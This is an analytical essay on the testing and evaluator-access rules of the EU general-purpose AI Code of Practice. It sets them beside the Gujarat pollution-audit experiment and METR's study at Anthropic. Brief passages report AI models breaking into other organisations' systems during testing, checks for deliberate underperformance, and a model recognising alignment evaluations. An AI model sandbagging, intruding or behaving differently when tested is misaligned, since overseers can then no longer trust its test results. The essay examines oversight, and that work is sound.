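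Google's Deep Think update would probably have needed a new assessment under these terms, since it more than doubled a reasoning score. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder case because flattery doesn't clearly belong to any of the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Public mental health appears only in a list of examples that signatories consider when looking for other risks. OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle.

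### Reading the text by its purpose

A recital, or introductory statement of principle, says that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important" because AI develops so quickly. This means that when the chapter's wording is unclear, signatories should choose the reading that best serves the aim of finding and reducing risk.

This targets creative compliance. The British company that controlled its subsidiary while avoiding both parts of the legal definition relied on courts reading only the words of the law. A court that asked why the law required combined accounts would probably have counted the subsidiary.

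The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this approach to the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It interprets the rules by their wording, context and purpose, and by a principle of EU law that a provision should have practical effect, then turns the result into a checklist. It doesn't cover the testing rules, but the same method would work for them.

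Considering a text's purpose doesn't settle every dispute. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, each could point to a sensible aim. OpenAI's reading avoided requiring safeguards against a danger that the company thought depended on autonomy, while the Midas Project's reading guarded against the chance that OpenAI had misjudged the model's autonomy.

### Lighter tests between full assessments

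Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" tests, which don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. Each signatory chooses the trigger points for these tests and must describe and justify them in its safety framework.

A developer could therefore choose a trigger that its own way of working rarely sets off. If it schedules a test every three months but updates its model every two weeks, about six updates could go out between tests. It might also pick an automated test on which the model has always done well.

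A bad result on a lighter test is supposed to lead to a deeper assessment, but this works only if the test can detect the problem. The developer must also do a full assessment if a change is large enough to undermine the justification for release, even if its own triggers don't call for one. The developer also judges whether a change is that large, at least until the AI Office questions it.

### How a chain of similarly safe models could avoid outside tests

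The Code relaxes several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators for the risk in question or give outside testers free access after launch. It may also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. It still has to test the model and send the AI Office a report.

To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different risk scenario. Its scores on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. It must also have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. But the developer may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk.

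This is a sensible way to treat a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But as with retest triggers, small increases can add up. Suppose outside evaluators test model A, which scores 40% on a weapons benchmark. The developer then compares each new model with the one before it:

| Model | Score | Increase over the previous model | Increase over model A |
|---|---|---|---|
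| A | 40% | – | – |
| B | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| F | 50% | 2 points | 10 points |
| K | 60% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every step looks minor. But K scores half as much again as A, and no outside evaluator has had to test anything since A.

The Code allows this only if B can itself become a reference model. A reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through the "full" assessment process, and in the second case the AI Office must have received its report. A developer could argue that B went through everything the Code required of it. The AI Office could reply that B's assessment wasn't full because it left out the outside tests. The Code doesn't expressly forbid a chain, but the AI Office would have the better argument, since its reading fits the Code's purpose and another passage refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full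 process.

Developers must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainties such as measurement error. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two equally capable models, so B's score of 42% is weak evidence that it is no more dangerous than A. A careful developer would want B to score well below A, or would use a longer test. With 10,000 questions, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.4 points, so the developer could measure each two-point step accurately and still call it minor. Because the safety margin covers only the error in each comparison, it doesn't limit the number of comparisons.

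The risk tiers that signatories define in their frameworks set a stronger limit. The developer must check every model against these tiers, with a separate safety margin, and the tiers don't change when the reference model does. A long enough chain should eventually reach a tier that requires stronger safeguards. But the developer both defines the tiers and checks the models against them, so the chain could still leave out the outside evaluator who might have disagreed. Comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders tested would close this gap.

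Any model already on the market when the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These models include o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose published reports left out a lot. The leading models are now far more capable, so this exemption matters mainly for smaller models.

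### When no outside evaluator is available

Appendix 3.5 requires tests by qualified outside evaluators who are financially independent of the developer and free to reach their own conclusions. But a developer may go ahead without them if it searches early and fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and without this exception a shortage could block a release through no fault of the developer. But the developer writes the call for evaluators and sets the terms. If it offers low pay, poor access and an inconvenient start date, it may get no suitable applicants.

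The Code offers some protection against this. The developer must promptly notify any evaluators it has identified, explain in its report how it met the conditions, and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An official could ask to see the call for evaluators and find out who replied. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the AI Office held on what should count as qualified and independent. The Code's text does not show how much access developers actually give outside evaluators.

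### What the public gets to see

Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential. They publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

A developer could therefore send the AI Office hundreds of pages of good evidence and publish two paragraphs. Its testing wouldn't be thin, but outside researchers couldn't tell. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are an example. A signatory must justify to the AI Office why it accepts the risk of losing control of a model. If OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra, the regulator has an explanation that readers of the system card don't have.

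Confidentiality lets a developer show the regulator material that it couldn't safely publish, but it also makes the system depend heavily on the AI Office having people who can read the reports critically. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish a report and gives officials little to inspect.

### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and an open one a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished them by when someone decides what the law demands. Lawmakers set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour before anyone drives, but if the law bans "excessive" speed, a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

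A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, and people can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow argued that rules therefore tend to suit conduct that is common and fairly uniform, because writing a rule once saves work in many later cases. Standards suit rare or varied conduct, where lawmakers would waste effort writing rules for cases that never arise.

By this reasoning, standards suit advanced AI. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, and methods change so quickly that a list of approved tests would soon be outdated. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, or fixed measures of success, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

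The final Code mixes precise rules with broad standards. Most of its exact numbers concern deadlines and paperwork, such as five sample answers or 15 business days, while it describes the required quality of a test with words like "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". A developer can meet a deadline to the letter but can't be sure that it has met one of these standards. The regulator can easily prove that a developer missed a deadline, but proving that a test fell short of the state of the art would take experts, time and probably a court case.

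One provision combines a standard with a rule. Companies must assign responsibility for risk clearly, and the Code presumes that they have done so if they follow a detailed list of steps. A similar list for testing would give developers more certainty, but it would also show them how to comply while avoiding meaningful tests. The presumption of compliance would therefore have to remain open to challenge when the results were uninformative.

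Open standards also let the regulated companies influence what the words mean. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The taskforce is a practical way to share technical knowledge, but the AI Office would have to ask whether a common practice produces useful evidence if it is to avoid the mistake of the judges in Edelman's study, who took the existence of a policy as a sign of fairness.

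### What developers and campaigners wanted

Large developers objected to the burden. Meta's Joel Kaplan said in July 2025 that the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The final text partly accommodates both of Google's concerns by allowing late filing and confidential reports.

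During the drafting, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the big model providers had too much influence and better access to the drafters than civil society groups did.

The safety chapter's drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They also warned that the text wouldn't be enough without more staff. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, a review of the Code about every two years, and a team to follow developments at the frontier of AI, a job they believed nobody at the AI Office had.

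### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to comply with the Act from August 2, 2025. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission couldn't enforce these rules until August 2, 2026, but it can now evaluate models itself, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

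The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the regulator very cooperative until then. The AI Office also opened a whistleblower tool, which the drafters had recommended, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

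The requests covered security, monitoring after release and how much access developers give outside evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the recipients. She said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

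By October, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

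It isn't clear that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. Lawyers have questioned whether it does. The Code's text is broader, since signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. It also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model, whereas SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. But the Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Commission's power to fine.

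*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet decided whether either company's testing was adequate. In September 2026, its web page still presented the July 2025 version of the Code.

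*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October the Commission faced complaints within the EU about how quickly it was enforcing the Act and with what resources. In November, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding obligations still rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including evaluation results and the computing power used, and to follow up its requests with its own tests, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

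## Who picks and pays the tester: pollution audits in Gujarat and outside tests of AI models

Outside checks on developers' claims are useful only if the checkers report what they find. New York City's hiring-tool auditors and the Code of Practice's outside evaluators are supposed to be independent, but the companies they examine choose them. A pollution experiment in western India provides the clearest evidence of how much that choice matters.

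### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

On paper the scheme had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulators, auditors and plants the researchers spoke to all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Industry had even sued to have the audits scrapped,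 arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Auditors known for leniency got more business.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system with four parts:

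1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not which readings the engineers would choose.
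4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution in both groups, collecting 2,953 samples from 408 plants. They could use the repeat readings to check what auditors had reported at the same pipe or chimney, and the survey to see whether the plants became cleaner.

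### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney gas. The repeat checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. If plants had adjusted their equipment to stay just within the law, the repeat readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

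The results for all pollutants together were:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess passes in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |
| Chance that a reported pass was true | about 66% | about 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one. Under the old system, the repeat checks found 44% of readings above the limit, but auditors reported only about 15% above it. The reform cut false passes by 81%. The ratio in the odds formula for judging how much a pass is worth rose from about 1.5 to about 7, although the limits and the measuring equipment stayed the same.

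Average pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks. It also did not make plants more likely to file a report, as roughly three in ten plants in both groups filed nothing in a given year.

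In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at the reformed plants than at the others, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the reform attracting more honest firms.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the repeat checks or the accuracy bonus. The researchers have some evidence that the bonus helped on its own, but that evidence doesn't come from the experiment's randomization.

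The parts probably depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could offset the effect of a higher official fee with a bribe. Repeat checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still win business. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain much. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than before, but an audit firm that had been skipping the measurements would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more to take them.

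The fall in pollution also required a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. Without such penalties, more honest audits might have done little to reduce pollution.

### What outside evaluators of AI models need

A developer can influence an outside evaluator without paying it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, says it took no money from Anthropic for its largest study of the company, only free use of Anthropic's models. But a developer controls access to its unreleased models and internal records, and an evaluator that offends the developer may not get access again.

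Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They then propose three levels, which they think match the Code of Practice's different standards for "appropriate" access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
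|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | See all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative methods |

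Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of writing a particular dangerous sentence. A tester with AL1 access would need 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. A tester with AL2 access could calculate the chance directly from the word probabilities. Background information also helps, because evaluators who know which tests the developer has run, and on which version of the model, can look for what the developer missed.

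Outside testers of AI models get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time a tester can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

An evaluator with AL3 access but no right to publish can inform only the developer, yet freedom to publish is not one of the three parts. A developer could also let an evaluator publish only good results, which would mislead readers more than publishing nothing. Evaluators therefore need to agree on publication terms with the developer before they know the results.

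### What access developers have given

Access has improved, at least for a few evaluators. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

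OpenAI has also given outside testers versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra that refuse fewer requests. Access remains uneven, though. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

The most extensive arrangement began in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions.

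Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator that works in the company's offices and on its equipment still depends on the company's goodwill.

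METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) said that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for its most detailed study yet. This is encouraging, but it was one developer's choice, and no rule prevents another from picking a more lenient evaluator.

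### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power used in each area of training, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

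*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but its numbers depended on records Anthropic chose to show it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks:

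| Analysis of the index | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run.

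Readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what made its research faster could show competitors how to do the same, but the company also decides which information that reason covers.

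METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to tell readers when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know the public case is incomplete, whereas a developer's ordinary summary may not show what is missing.

The study also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. The public version of the August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but that it was plausible the company had exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

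The figure of 1.97 is much weaker evidence of misreporting than the Gujarat readings just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues had many readings and an independent measurement to compare with each, while 1.97 was a single uncertain estimate. Anthropic had also shared its doubts with METR. Still, the public wording, though accurate, left readers with a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported.

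In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

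### Audit cards and frontier AI auditing

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. It would state who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. This would help readers distinguish a four-day test by a paid consultant from an eleven-week investigation.

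Disclosure in a card doesn't make an evaluator less dependent on the developer, though. A developer could hire a lenient evaluator, disclose this and still comply fully. In Gujarat, everyone knew that plants chose and paid their auditors, but that alone had not made the reports honest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more ambitious audits that would cover a whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making, not only the models it releases. It defines four levels of assurance. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's own claims. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

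Under the proposal, an audit finding would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, for example after an update. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. Several of the 48 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI, so they have experience of what goes wrong but also stand to gain from a larger market for audits.

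They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created in 2002 to oversee audits of company accounts. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But Gujarat's regulator already had that power under the old system, and false reports were still widespread. Repeat checks would make the power more credible by showing which auditors were wrong. Brundage and colleagues say payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit should be "urgently explored". The Gujarat results suggest giving this high priority.

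Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the focus on auditing is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outsiders should investigate the underlying questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

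Six weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic showed how difficult this is, because the evidence readers most needed was also what Anthropic most wanted to protect. A regulator with the full report could partly solve this problem by checking METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

### Security, scarce expertise and delay

Any outsider with deep access could leak information. An evaluator could reveal how a model works or how to bypass its safeguards, and one that tests several companies' models could pass ideas between them. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent METR's credits. Later, someone probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but called the incidents near-misses.

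Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and software that lets evaluators run an analysis without copying the model. This seems reasonable for most tests, although they take staff time to set up. The objection is strongest for AL3 access to a model with dangerous abilities, because one leak could do serious harm.

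Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Those who best understand how to test for biological or cyber risks may already work for a developer, or want to. Growing the profession quickly could bring in firms that run standard tests and sign standard reports. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The third objection is that a month of outside testing before each release would significantly delay developers that release models every few weeks. But evaluators who work inside a company all year don't have to start from scratch for each release. METR's eleven weeks, for example, were not tied to one model's launch.

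### Whether Gujarat's reform would work for AI

An AI regulator could copy the Gujarat experiment fairly directly. It could keep a list of qualified testers, assign one to each developer at random, and pay them from a levy on the industry. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. Developers could no longer choose a lenient tester, and testers would have a reason to be accurate.

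Random assignment would be less effective with few evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three organisations can run a particular weapons test, a developer will soon know all of them, and each will expect to work with it again. A central fund would still help, because the evaluator's income would no longer depend on pleasing one company.

Repeat checks work better for some kinds of AI testing than others. Two teams can put the same 500 questions to the same version of a model and compare scores, much as two teams can sample the same chimney. Repeating an evaluation can't easily settle whether AI accounts for 80% or 50% of an acceleration, and a bonus for accuracy on such a judgement might reward evaluators for agreeing with one another. For these questions, publishing the evidence or showing it to a second group of experts would be a better check.

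Even in Gujarat, plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could run their filters harder on those days. An independent tester also won't help if an AI model recognises the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.
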